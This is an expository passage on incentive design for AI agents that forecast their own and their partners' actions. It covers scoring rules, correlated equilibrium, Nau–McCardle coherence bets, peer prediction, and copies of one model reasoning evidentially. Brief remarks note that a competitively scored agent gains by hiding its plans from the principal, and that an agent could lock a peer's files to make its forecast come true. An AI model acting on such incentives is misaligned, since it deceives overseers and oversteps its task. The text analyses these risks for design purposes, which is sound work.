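Competition works differently when one of the forecasters controls the event. Suppose an agent and a peer both forecast the agent's action, and neither sees the other's forecast. The agent's pay is

U + α · [S(q, a) − S(r, a)],

where q is its own report and r is the peer's forecast. Both scores contain the same sum of squares, so the reward for predictability cancels. The agent's expected pay is

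expected U + α · [(squared distance between r and p) − (squared distance between q and p)].

The agent still does best by reporting honestly, which makes the second distance zero. But its behaviour determines p, so it can also increase its reward by doing something the peer didn't expect, which increases the first distance.

In the game with news, this has the useful effect that "always A" is not an equilibrium at any positive α. Suppose both agents always take A and their peers expect this. If one agent plans to switch to B on news days, its expected common reward is still 9, because switching alone doesn't change the reward on those days. But its probability of taking A falls from 1 to 0.9, which earns it (0.1² + 0.1²)α = 0.02α for the surprise.

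If both agents switch on the news and their peers expect it, each earns 9.8 and nothing for surprise. The most tempting departure is to take B every day. The agent then matches its partner only on news days, for an expected common reward of 0.8, but it earns 1.62α for surprise. It prefers this when

0.8 + 1.62α > 9.8, or α > 5.56.

"Always B" stops being stable at a lower α. It gives each agent a reward of 6.2. An agent that switches to always taking A gets no common reward but gets 2α for surprise, so it gains by switching when α is above 3.1. The table compares the rewards.

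| What the accuracy payment rewards | "Switch on the news" is an equilibrium | "Always A" is an equilibrium | "Always B" is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent's own score** | up to α = 4.44 | at any α | at any α |
| **The report only, by separate training** | at any α | at any α, but trying B on news days costs nothing | at any α |
| **Accuracy estimated from independent runs** | at any α | at any α, but trying B on news days costs nothing | at any α |
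| **The agent's lead over a peer** | up to α = 5.56 | only at α = 0 | up to α = 3.1 |

In the plain 10/6 game, the reward for surprise can stop the worse format, B, from being an equilibrium. When both agents take B, one that switches to A gets 2α instead of 6, so it gains by switching if α is above 3. When both take A, one that switches to B gets 2α instead of 10, so A remains an equilibrium up to α = 5. When α is between 3 and 5, the only equilibrium is for both to take A.

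A principal would have to know the payoffs well to set α in this range. When α is above 5, the only equilibrium is for each agent to pick a format at random before it reports, then report its pick with certainty and follow it. At α = 6, each picks A 75% of the time. Every report is honest, but the formats don't match in 37.5% of runs, and the average common reward is 6. Competition also removes the potential, because the agent gains when the peer's forecast is wrong and the peer gains when it is right. Agents that take turns improving their own payoffs can then keep changing their plans forever.

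The incentive to surprise is weak for small changes. An agent that switches from "always A" to taking B on one in ten news days gains only 0.0002α, so an agent that learns in small steps might hardly notice. An agent that reasons about its reward could notice the incentive easily. It would also benefit from hiding its plans from the peer, which is a bad incentive for a principal that asked for forecasts to understand its agents.

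The principal can avoid rewarding predictable behaviour by having two outside programs compete to forecast the agent's action, while the agent earns only U. But both programs would have less information about the agent's plans than the agent has, and if one had more than the other, it might again gain by steering the agent towards predictable actions.

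## When do the agents' predictions about one another fit together?

Suppose the principal also asks each agent how likely its partners are to take each action. The principal can test whether these forecasts fit together by checking whether they could all follow from the same initial beliefs. Agents with different information should often give different numbers for the same action, so requiring the numbers to match is right only if all the agents know the same things.

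### Different numbers from one prior

Suppose agent 2 will use format A tomorrow if a server is working and format B if it is broken. Agent 1 looks after the server and already knows its state. Agent 2 sees only an alarm, which sometimes fails to go off. The probabilities in the table come from an example in Waggoner and Chen's *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014).

| Situation | Probability | Agent 1's forecast that agent 2 takes A | Agent 2's self-prediction of A |
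|---|---|---|---|
| **Server works** | 40% | 100% | 53% |
| **Server broken, no alarm** | 35% | 0% | 53% |
| **Server broken, alarm** | 25% | 0% | 0% |

If agent 2 hears no alarm, it could be in either of the first two situations, so it gives A a probability of 0.40/0.75, or 53%. On three days in four, the two forecasts are about 50 percentage points apart, although both agents are honest and neither has made a mistake.

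The probabilities in the second column are a *common prior*, one joint distribution from which each agent derives its beliefs by adding its private information. A principal can look for signs of a common prior by comparing the agents' average forecasts over many days. Here both agents average 40%, since agent 2 forecasts 53% on three quarters of days and 0% on the rest. If agent 2's forecasts averaged 60% instead, the two agents could not both be reasoning correctly from this prior.

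If agent 1 tells agent 2 that the server is broken, agent 2 also moves to 0%. In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a result that covers such cases. If agents share a prior and their forecasts of an event are *common knowledge*, the forecasts must be equal. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. So the principal can expect equal numbers from agents that have read each other's forecasts and finished revising their own, but not from sealed reports.

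### Correlated equilibrium

Beliefs can follow from a common prior even if the agents' actions make no sense given those beliefs. A *correlated equilibrium* also requires the actions to be sensible. Imagine a signal that picks a combination of actions at random and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution of combinations is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, having been told its part, can do better by taking another action while the others follow the signal. In symbols, for every agent i and all actions a and b,

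Σ p(a, others' actions) · [uᵢ(a, others' actions) − uᵢ(b, others' actions)] ≥ 0,

where uᵢ is the agent's payoff and the sum runs over everything the others might do. In a Nash equilibrium the agents' choices are also independent, so an agent learns nothing about its partners from its own part.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates this with the game of chicken. Two players can each be cautious or bold. Both get 6 if both are cautious and 0 if both are bold. Otherwise the bold player gets 7 and the cautious one 2. A signal picks one of the three combinations other than "both bold", each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only its own move. A player told to be cautious knows the other is equally likely to be cautious or bold, so it expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from being bold. A player told to be bold knows the other is cautious,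 so it gets 7 from obeying instead of 6. So both obey, and each earns 5 on average. Without a signal, the most each can earn on average in an equilibrium that treats them alike is 4⅔.

When agents share one reward, a signal can't improve on the best combination of actions, which is already an equilibrium. In the 10/6 game, a distribution is a correlated equilibrium if an agent told to take A thinks its partner will take A with probability at least 3/8, and an agent told to take B thinks this probability is at most 3/8. The average common reward can then be anything from 3.75 to 10, and the agents mismatch with probability at most 15/32. The mixed Nash equilibrium has the lowest average reward and the highest probability of a mismatch. If the signal arrives before the reports, the accuracy payment doesn't change these conditions, because an agent can report its action with certainty whether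 or not it follows the signal.

Aumann proves that agents can reach a correlated equilibrium without anyone sending a signal. If they have a common prior, and each always takes the action with the highest expected payoff given what it knows, then their actions form a correlated equilibrium. To see why, suppose agent 1 takes A in several situations. In each of them, A is at least as good as B given what the agent knows, so A is also at least as good on average across all of them, which is the condition above. The agents need a common prior so that the same distribution gives the right averages for every agent. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium can arise in this way.

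Without a common prior, the result mostly fails. Aumann gives a zero-sum game in which each player can expect to win 3, because each believes it will outguess the other. Agents with a common reward can make a similar mistake. In the earlier example where agent 1 takes A expecting agent 2 to take A, and agent 2 takes B expecting agent 1 to take B, agent 1 expects 10 and agent 2 expects 6, but both get 0.

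Aumann defends the common prior assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) calls the assumption controversial. AI agents with different training may well start from different probabilities, so a principal has reason to test for a common prior instead of assuming one.

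Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, also supports the concept by listing requirements for any method that recommends joint behaviour in games. The method must never recommend an action that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Duplicating an action under a new name must not change anything of substance. If a recommendation is right for each of two possible sets of payoffs, it must also be right when the players don't know which set applies. Correlated equilibrium is the only method that meets these requirements, two more technical conditions, and the condition that the method recommends something in every game.

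### What Nash equilibrium needs in addition

A principal that wants its agents in a Nash equilibrium needs them to know more about each other. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that two agents' forecasts form a Nash equilibrium if each agent knows the payoffs, knows the other's forecast, and knows that the other maximises its expected payoff. If agent 2 thinks that agent 1 might take action A, then A must be a best reply to agent 1's forecast, because agent 2 knows that forecast and knows that agent 1 maximises its expected payoff. The same holds with the agents swapped. Neither agent has to randomise, because the probabilities describe only its partner's uncertainty about what it will do.

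With three or more agents, a Nash equilibrium isn't guaranteed even if the agents know each other's forecasts, share a prior, act rationally and agree about each agent separately. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players each choose heads or tails, and everyone gives each of them a 50% chance of heads. A third player can take a sure 2 or bet on the other two matching, which pays 3 if they match and 0 if they don't. It has reason to think they match 75% of the time, so it values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. The players meet all the conditions above, but "50%, 50%, bet" is not a Nash equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium the first two players would choose independently. They would then match only half the time, and the bet would be worth 1.5, less than the sure 2.

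For three or more agents, Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem requires a common prior and forecasts that are common knowledge. Each forecast must give a probability to every combination of the other agents' actions. A principal that publishes only the self-predictions doesn't provide these joint probabilities, since two reports of 50% don't determine how often the two agents will match. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Brandl cites three later papers that weaken the common-knowledge requirement. Agents can also end up in a Nash equilibrium by accident.

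### Betting against the whole team

*Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) starts from what an outsider can see, without assuming a common prior. Its argument yields a check that a principal could run.

1. An agent that takes A when it could have taken B reveals that it prefers A's payoff. It should therefore accept a bet in which it receives what A pays and gives up what B would have paid, given what the others do. The bet counts only if the agent takes A.
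2. An outside observer may choose the stakes of all such bets, for every agent and every pair of actions. The stakes can be zero but not negative.
3. She writes the stakes down beforehand and gives each agent one sealed envelope per action. After acting, each agent opens the envelope for the action it took, and everyone settles up.
4. An outcome fails the check if the observer can choose stakes with which she never loses, whatever the agents do, and makes a profit if that outcome occurs. Otherwise Nau and McCardle call the outcome *jointly coherent*.

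One of their examples is small enough to work through. In each cell, the first number is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes top** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 goes bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

The observer puts a stake of 2 on agent 1's bet that bottom is better than top, and a stake of 1 on agent 2's bet that right is better than left.

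| Outcome | Agent 1's bet | Agent 2's bet | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top, left** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Top, right** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Bottom, left** | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| **Bottom, right** | −2 | +1 | +1 |

She never loses, and she profits from every outcome except "top, left". Agent 1 should never go bottom, because top gives it more reward whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 should go right only if it expects agent 1 to go bottom, which would be a mistake by agent 1.

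Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it a positive probability. In a correlated equilibrium, each of these bets has an expected value of at least zero for the agent that accepts it, so the observer's expected gain is at most zero. The observer therefore cannot choose stakes that never lose and that win on an outcome with positive probability. The converse follows from a standard theorem on linear inequalities, which implies that either some stakes beat the outcome or some correlated equilibrium gives it a positive probability, but not both. Every game has at least one jointly coherent outcome.

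In the 10/6 game, all four outcomes pass the check. An agent that takes A wins 10 times the stake on its bet if its partner also takes A, so the observer loses whenever both take A, unless she sets the stakes on A to zero. The same is true of B, so she can avoid a loss only by making no bets. Even a mismatch, which gives the agents no reward, therefore passes.

The check can become stricter after the agents report, if the principal includes the accuracy scores in the payoffs. Suppose both agents have reported A with certainty and α = 4. If its partner takes A, an agent gets 18 less from taking B than from taking A. If its partner takes B, it gets 2 less. An agent that takes B therefore loses its bet either way, so only "both take A" is coherent. If α is below 3, all four outcomes pass the check again.

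### Checking the stated beliefs

The check is also stricter if it covers the agents' forecasts of each other. The principal should ask for these in conditional form: "If you take A, how likely is your partner to take A? And if you take B?" Nau and McCardle warn that asking for a single unconditional forecast implicitly imposes Nash equilibrium. If a shared signal leads both agents to take A half the time and B half the time, each would give its partner a 50% chance of taking A, and so would agents that toss separate coins. Asked the conditional questions, the agents with the shared signal would answer 100% and 0%, while those with separate coins would answer 50% to both.

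The observer may now also bet at the odds that each agent has stated. An outcome passes together with the forecasts if some correlated equilibrium gives the outcome a positive probability and implies exactly those conditional forecasts. In the 10/6 game, this comes down to two conditions when all the forecasts are strictly between 0% and 100%:

- An agent's forecast that its partner takes A is at least 3/8 if the agent itself takes A, and at most 3/8 if it takes B.
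- Both agents have the same *odds ratio*. To find an agent's ratio, turn its two forecasts into odds (90% becomes 9 to 1) and divide the odds given A by the odds given B.

Suppose agent 1 answers 90% and 20%. Its odds are 9 and 1/4, and their ratio is 36. Agent 2 answers 80% and 10%, which gives odds of 4 and 1/9, whose ratio is also 36. The four forecasts all differ, but they follow from one prior. Under that prior, out of 85 runs, both agents take A in 36, both take B in 36, only agent 1 takes A in 4, and only agent 2 takes A in 9.

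If agent 2 answers 80% and 20% instead, its ratio is 16 and no prior fits. The observer can then offer four bets, each of which is fair by the odds of the agent that accepts it:

| Outcome | Agent 1's bet | Agent 2's bet | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both take A** | +1.0 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| **Agent 1 takes A, agent 2 takes B** | −9.0 | +8.0 | +1.0 |
| **Agent 1 takes B, agent 2 takes A** | −6.4 | +5.6 | +0.8 |
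| **Both take B** | +1.6 | −2.0 | +0.4 |

Agent 1, for example, expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 from its bet if it takes A. Neither agent would see anything wrong with its own bets, but together they lose, whatever happens.

This version of the check also catches some mismatches that passed before. Suppose agent 1 takes A, certain that agent 2 will also take A, while agent 2 takes B, certain that agent 1 will also take B. Any prior that implies these forecasts gives zero probability to the outcome that occurred. If every agent had instead put the chance of a match at 90%, the common prior would give mismatches a 10% probability, so a single mismatch would not show that the forecasts are inconsistent.

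Agents that round their answers will rarely have exactly equal odds ratios, so a principal would do better to look at how much the observer can win for given stakes than to apply a strict pass or fail. Nau and McCardle have doubts about demanding exact probabilities, because players would have to agree on which correlated equilibrium they were in, even where it didn't matter for their choices, and might put more work into coordinating their forecasts than into choosing their actions. The principal should also calculate the bets without settling them, because real winnings would be another private reward. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau, 1992) develops a version of the theory for games in which agents have private information about the payoffs.

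### Using only the self-predictions

A principal may have only the self-predictions, which show how often each agent takes each action but not how often each combination of actions occurs. Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick (2026), in *In Search of Lost Correlation*, work out which sets of these frequencies could come from a correlated equilibrium.

In an example from Chambers and colleagues, two players each get 9 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 chooses each action half the time, while player 2 chooses A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time. These frequencies don't fit any correlated equilibrium. When player 2 chooses B, player 1 can be choosing A at most 10% of the time, or player 2 would do better by switching to A. So player 1 can choose A while player 2 chooses B in at most 7.5% of all rounds. But player 1 chooses A in 50% of rounds and player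 2 does so in only 25%, so this mismatch must occur in at least 25% of rounds. Chambers and colleagues also express the conflict as the profit an observer can make by selling the players advice, which averages 7/4 per round when the fees depend only on each player's own action.

Their method gives a test for the 10/6 game. Suppose agent 1 predicts that it will take A 90% of the time, and agent 2 predicts 60% for itself. By these predictions, agent 2 takes B in 40% of runs and agent 1 in only 10%, so agent 2 must take B while agent 1 takes A in at least 30% of runs. In a correlated equilibrium, this could happen in at most 3/8 of the runs where agent 2 takes B, or 15% of all runs. At least one agent must therefore be misjudging its partner, misreporting or choosing badly. To be consistent with a 90% report from agent 1, agent 2's report must be between 84% and about 94%. These limits assume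 that the payoffs are the same in every run, so they don't apply to the game with news.

Two reports of 50% pass, but they give the principal reason to doubt that the agents are choosing independently. If they were, each would do better by always taking A, so 50/50 is not a Nash equilibrium. Agents that follow a shared signal could do well with the same frequencies. Chambers and colleagues suggest using this difference to detect collusion or communication.

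### Paying agents to agree

A principal could try to make the forecasts fit together by rewarding agents when their answers match, a method known as *output agreement*. In the ESP game, for example, two people see the same picture and score points when they type the same word. Waggoner and Chen point out that a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know the species.

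The server example shows how badly this can go. Suppose the principal asks both agents which format agent 2 will use, and gives each a reward of 1 if their answers match. Agent 2 might start by giving the more likely format based on what it knows, answering A when it hears no alarm and B when it hears one. When agent 1 sees that the server is broken, it knows that the true answer is B, but there is a 58% chance that agent 2 has heard no alarm and will answer A. So agent 1 answers A too. Agent 2 can work out that agent 1 now always answers A, so it answers A even when it hears the alarm. Both agents then always answer A, even though it is right on only 40% of days and they both know it is wrong on a quarter of days.

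If the principal asks for a probability and rewards the agents for giving similar ones, the same kind of reasoning leads both to answer 40% every day, whatever they have seen. That is the probability in their common prior, which is their only common knowledge in this example. Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which players answer according to their common knowledge. They also prove that if nobody can check the answers, no payment scheme can guarantee a strict equilibrium with more informative answers unless it assumes something about what the players know. Under very weak conditions, every such scheme also has an equilibrium in which the answers contain no information.

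Combining the two kinds of penalty weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose each agent's penalty is the squared error of its forecast plus the squared difference from its partner's forecast, with equal weights. In equilibrium, agent 1 reports 75% when it knows that agent 2 will take A and 16% when it knows that agent 2 won't. Agent 2 reports 51% without an alarm and 8% with one.

Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, find a further problem when agents form finely graded impressions but can answer only "high" or "low". In their main example, agents judge the quality of an essay with some random error, and should answer "high" if their impression is above 0.1, where 0 is average. An agent with an impression of 0.11 thinks a peer has only a 48% chance of being above the threshold, so it answers "low". This raises the effective threshold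 to, say, 0.13, and agents just above the new threshold then have the same reason to answer "low". Eventually every agent answers "low" for every essay.

Output agreement is a simple form of *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how their reports relate to those of others. More elaborate forms reduce empty agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh's (2013) version subtracts a penalty based on how often agents give each answer on other tasks, so always giving the same answer pays less. Frongillo and colleagues find that this version is more stable, but in many cases only one threshold works, and the person running the scheme can't choose it.

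Peer prediction is meant for questions whose answers are unknown, subjective or hard to find, such as the quality of an essay, and researchers have also used it to train language models. The principal doesn't need it for actions, which it can see. It can score agent 1's forecast of agent 2 against what agent 2 does, using a strictly proper score, and reward agent 1 accordingly. If the forecast is sealed and the agents act simultaneously, agent 1 can't influence agent 2's action, so the score doesn't reward it for making agent 2 more predictable. On longer tasks the score might reward this, because agent 1 could lock agent 2's files to make its forecast come true. Peer prediction might still be useful for questions that the principal can't check by watching, such as what agent 2 would have done if the server had failed.

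### Forecasts that match the record

If the same agents work together many times, calibrated forecasts can take the place of a common prior. An agent is *calibrated* if, over all the rounds in which it gave its partner a 70% chance of taking A, the partner took A 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. In 1997, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that if every agent is calibrated and takes the best action given its forecast, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

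The 10/6 game shows why. An agent takes A only when it gives its partner at least a 3/8 chance of taking A. Because it is calibrated, its partner must in fact have taken A in at least 3/8 of those rounds. In the rounds when the agent took B, its partner took A at most 3/8 of the time. These are the two conditions for a correlated equilibrium, and both agents meet them without having agreed on anything beforehand. (Each agent must always respond to the same forecast in the same way.)

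This rules out the endless swapping described earlier, in which each agent in effect forecast that its partner would repeat its last choice and was wrong every time. In the long run, calibrated agents would mismatch in at most 15 of every 32 rounds and earn an average common reward of at least 3.75. Two agents that always forecast B and always take B are perfectly calibrated and keep earning 6.

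## What if the agents are copies of one another?

A principal can build a team from one model by running it several times. The copies share a policy, so they all have the same probability of taking any given action. This suits tasks where the agents should all do the same thing, such as choosing a file format, but causes problems when they should do different things.

Suppose two copies each choose task X or task Y, and the common reward U is 1 if they choose different tasks and 0 otherwise. This is the earlier two-task game, with a smaller reward and sealed reports. If the shared policy takes X with probability x, the copies choose different tasks with probability 2x(1 − x). This is highest at x = 1/2, where U averages 0.5. Two agents with separate policies could split the tasks and always get 1.

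### Reporting before choosing

Now add the quadratic score. Each copy honestly reports its probabilities, then picks its task at random. Its expected score is x² + (1 − x)², which is also the chance that both copies pick the same task. Any change of policy that raises the score therefore lowers U by the same amount. Each copy expects

2x(1 − x) + α · [1 − 2x(1 − x)] = α + (1 − α) · 2x(1 − x).

When α is below 1, randomising evenly is still the best shared policy. When α is above 1, the best policy is to always choose the same task, so both copies do X (or both do Y) and U falls to 0. At α = 2, each copy gets 1.5 from randomising evenly and 2 from always choosing X. If the principal pooled the scores, the best policy would change at α = 0.5 instead.

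One solution, as in the 10/6 game, is to let each copy choose its task by tossing a coin before it reports. Its score is then 1 for every x, so the best x is again 1/2, whatever α is. The copies need separate coins, because two copies that run the same program with the same random seed will always pick the same task.

A better way is to give the copies different labels. The shared policy can then be "do X if your label is 1, and Y if it is 2", which always splits the tasks. If the copies learn their labels before they report, both reports are certain and correct.

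| Order of events | Best shared policy | U | Each copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report, then pick (α below 1)** | X half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Report, then pick (α above 1)** | always the same task | 0 | 1 |
| **Pick, then report** | X half the time | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Get a label, then report** | one task for each label | 1 | 1 |

Whether the copies split the tasks can depend on when they learn their labels. If a copy learns its label only after reporting, and both labels are equally likely, its honest report is 50/50. Splitting the tasks then earns a reward of 1 + 0.5α, while always doing the same task earns α, so the copies stop splitting the tasks when α is above 2.

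### When a shared policy is an equilibrium

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that no copy can do better by being the only one to leave a locally best shared policy, if the agents earn only a common reward and are interchangeable. A shared policy is locally best if no small change to it, made by all the copies together, would raise the reward. The result also holds when the copies have labels, as long as each copy is equally likely to get any label when the principal chooses the policy.

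To see why, suppose one copy could raise the reward by switching to some action. If all the copies shift a tiny probability δ to that action, the chance that this changes one copy's action is proportional to δ, while the chance that it changes two or more is proportional to δ² or less. For small enough δ, the gain from changing one action outweighs any loss from changing several, so the shared policy was not locally best.

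In the two-task game, if the shared policy takes X 60% of the time, U is 0.48. One copy could raise U to 0.6 by always taking Y, and both copies could also raise it by shifting slightly toward Y. If the policy takes X 50% of the time, neither change raises U. Emmons and colleagues use a game with the same structure, in which two self-driving taxis should serve different groups of passengers. If both taxis choose by tossing a coin, retraining only one of them can't improve the result.

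An equilibrium can still be a bad shared policy. In the 10/6 game, copies that take A with probability x earn 10x² + 6(1 − x)² on average. This is lowest at x = 3/8, the mixed equilibrium. Training that improves the shared policy in small steps moves x away from 3/8, toward A if x starts above 3/8 and toward B if it starts below. So copies avoid the worst of the three equilibria, but they can still end up on B.

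Accuracy scores weaken the theorem because they make the agents' rewards differ. Emmons and colleagues show that if rewards differ only slightly, no copy can gain much by deviating from the shared policy on its own. But their agents can randomise over complete plans, such as "report X with certainty and do X". Copies that must report before picking can't do this, and their best shared policy may not be an equilibrium. At α = 0.5, each copy earns 0.75 by reporting 50/50 and randomising. If one copy instead reported X with certainty and did X, it would earn 0.5 from the common reward and 0.5 from its score, or 1 in total.

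### When copies drift apart

In equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing alone, but two agents might gain by changing together in different directions. If one copy takes X with probability 0.5 + d and the other with probability 0.5 − d, the common reward is 0.5 + 2d², so any difference between them raises it. Once one copy leans toward X, the other does best to take Y. Copies that keep learning separately could drift from 50/50 to one always taking X and the other always taking Y. The principal would welcome the higher reward, but reports of 50/50 would no longer be honest.

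Emmons and colleagues prove that this instability is typical. Except in some special games with ties, a locally best shared policy is stable against small joint changes if and only if it doesn't randomise. They tested how often randomising occurs in computer-generated games with 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions. When the payoffs were random, the best shared policy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the game's size. In games where the players should all choose the same action, it was always stable.

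Taking the same action can also be better than trying to take different ones. In one of their examples, ten robots get a reward of 1 if they all take action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes b and the rest take c, and 0 otherwise. Robots with a shared policy and no labels could aim for the second outcome by each taking b 10% of the time and c otherwise, but they would succeed only 39% of the time. They do better by all taking a, which guarantees a reward of 1.

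### One copy's choice as evidence about another

So far, the copies have known their policy. Suppose instead that a copy thinks training is equally likely to have left it with a policy that takes X 90% of the time or one that takes X 10% of the time. Before acting, it gives both itself and its partner a 50% chance of taking X. If it then finds itself taking X, the first policy becomes 90% likely, and the chance that its partner also takes X rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

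A copy that could work out its own policy in advance would learn even more. If it predicted that it would choose X with 90% probability, it could predict the same for its partner. It would then learn nothing more about its partner from its own action, because the two copies choose independently once the policy is fixed.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that reason this way. A standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and updates them on what it observes. The paper's *embedded* agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes both its own behaviour and everything else, including the other agents. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and updates its beliefs on both. If it thinks the others may resemble it, its own actions are evidence about theirs. Meulemans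 and colleagues say such resemblance commonly arises when agents come from the same base model or have found similar solutions to similar problems.

An agent can learn faster if it assumes that its partner resembles it. By one measure, a Bayesian agent's total prediction error is never more than −log of the prior probability it gave to the true universe. Suppose an agent gives the true shared policy a prior probability of 1%. If it assumes that its partner is a copy, the limit is 4.6. If it treats its partner's policy as a separate unknown with the same prior, the true pair of policies has a prior probability of only 0.01%, and the limit is 9.2. The actual errors may be well below these limits, so the gain can be smaller than the difference between them.

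### The grain of truth

These predictions become accurate if the agent's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it doesn't rule out what is really happening. In symbols, there must be a positive constant C such that

ρ(h) ≥ C · ν(h)

for every possible history h, where ρ(h) is the probability the agent gives to that history and ν(h) is its true probability. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1. Since an embedded agent also predicts itself, its self-predictions become honest in the long run. It needs no accuracy payment, because it learns about itself from its own past actions.

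The condition is hard to meet when agents learn about each other. Suppose agent 1 considers a set of policies that agent 2 might have. Agent 2's best policy depends on its beliefs about agent 1, and may lie outside that set. Agent 1 can add the missing policy, but this changes its beliefs and so its best policy, which may now lie outside the set that agent 2 considers. If agent 2 then expands its set, the same problem can recur for agent 1.

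Some small sets of policies avoid this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes one from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who posed the problem in 1993. Two players repeat a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every policy in the set cooperates until some round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If a player believes that the other has such a policy, its own best policy is also in the set. Several later papers proved that a grain of truth is impossible for richer sets under various conditions.

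### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, an agent that considers another action assumes that its partner's action would stay the same. Meulemans and colleagues replace this assumption with the agent's conditional forecast of what its partner will do if the agent takes that action. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent chooses the best action according to its own conditional forecasts, and its predictions match what happens. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents evaluate actions they don't take by a common method that reflects their actual similarity.

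| Equilibrium | If an agent considers another action, it expects its partner's action to |
|---|---|
| **Nash** | stay the same |
| **Subjective embedded** | change as its own beliefs imply |
| **Embedded** | change as the agents' true similarity implies |

Suppose two embedded agents play the same game repeatedly, see all the actions and know their own payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that play comes arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents' priors contain a grain of truth and rule out none of their own actions. Guaranteeing an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions. By contrast, Kalai and Lehrer's standard Bayesian agents approach a Nash equilibrium in such games.

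A prisoner's dilemma between two copies shows the difference. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. If an embedded agent is sure that its partner will do the same as it does, it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it is unsure, cooperating gains 1 when the partner is a copy and loses 1 when the partner chooses independently, so it cooperates when it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a copy.

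Meulemans and colleagues work out how two such agents might discover that they are copies. Suppose each agent starts with a 10% belief that the other is identical, and otherwise thinks the other's policy was drawn separately from the same prior. The prior gives 5% to policies that always defect, and each round of defection rules out half of the remaining policies that don't. Both agents defect at first. After four rounds, a separately drawn policy would have had only an 11% chance of producing the same defections, so a copy is now the more likely explanation. Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

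If each agent started with a 4% belief that the other was a copy, they would defect forever, because policies that always defect would explain the record too well for a copy ever to become more likely. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria covered by the convergence theorem, and the prior determines which one the agents reach.

In the 10/6 game, the same reasoning can lead copies to switch from format B to A. An agent that expects an independent partner to take B, but thinks its partner is a copy with probability s, expects a reward of 10 × s from A and 6 from B. It takes A if s is above 60%. The accuracy score doesn't change this threshold. The reasoning doesn't help in the two-task game. A copy that expects its partner to make the same choice gets 0 from either task, so it still needs a coin or a label.

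### Should a choice count as evidence?

The embedded agents follow *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action an agent would most like to learn it had taken. The rival *causal decision theory* considers only the action's effects. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, a causal reasoner argues that its choice doesn't affect the other copy's, and that defecting gives it 1 more unit of reward whatever the other copy does.

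An evidential reasoner replies that two copies never make different choices. If both reason causally, each gets 1, and if both reason evidentially, each gets 2. A causal reasoner can answer that each agent in the second pair was lucky to have a partner who cooperated, and could have had 3 by defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential reasoning. They note that today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent the effect of intervening on an action. They also argue that universes with similar agents are simpler to describe, so the agents' choices are linked under a prior that favours simple explanations. The second argument is a reason to expect similar partners, but a causal reasoner can accept it and still refuse to cooperate.

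Treating correlations as reasons to act also carries a risk. Suppose agents usually take A when a server is fast. Taking A is evidence that the server is fast, but it won't speed up a slow one. An agent that hasn't checked the server might choose A just because of that evidence. An agent that has already checked avoids this mistake, because it learns nothing new about the speed from its choice.

Experience may not settle the dispute. Two copies that always cooperate never see what would have happened if one had defected. Each can keep believing that the other would have defected too. The same record also fits the belief that the other would have cooperated anyway, and a copy that believed this would have reason to defect. Meulemans and colleagues have to define these conditional forecasts as a limit, in which each agent defects with a small probability that shrinks to zero.

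The two theories disagree less about what the principal should do. When the principal chooses a policy for all the copies, its choice causes all of their actions, so both theories recommend the policy that is best when every copy follows it. If the copies' only reward is the shared one, Emmons and colleagues' theorem also means that a copy that follows causal decision theory has no reason to deviate from that policy.

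An accuracy score can bring the conflict back. In the earlier example with α = 0.5, a causal copy that must report before picking has an incentive to leave the 50/50 policy and report X with certainty. If its partner does the same, each gets 0.5 instead of 0.75. Letting the copies pick first removes this incentive, because each then expects 1 from the shared policy and can't do better by deviating alone.

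### Reflective oracles

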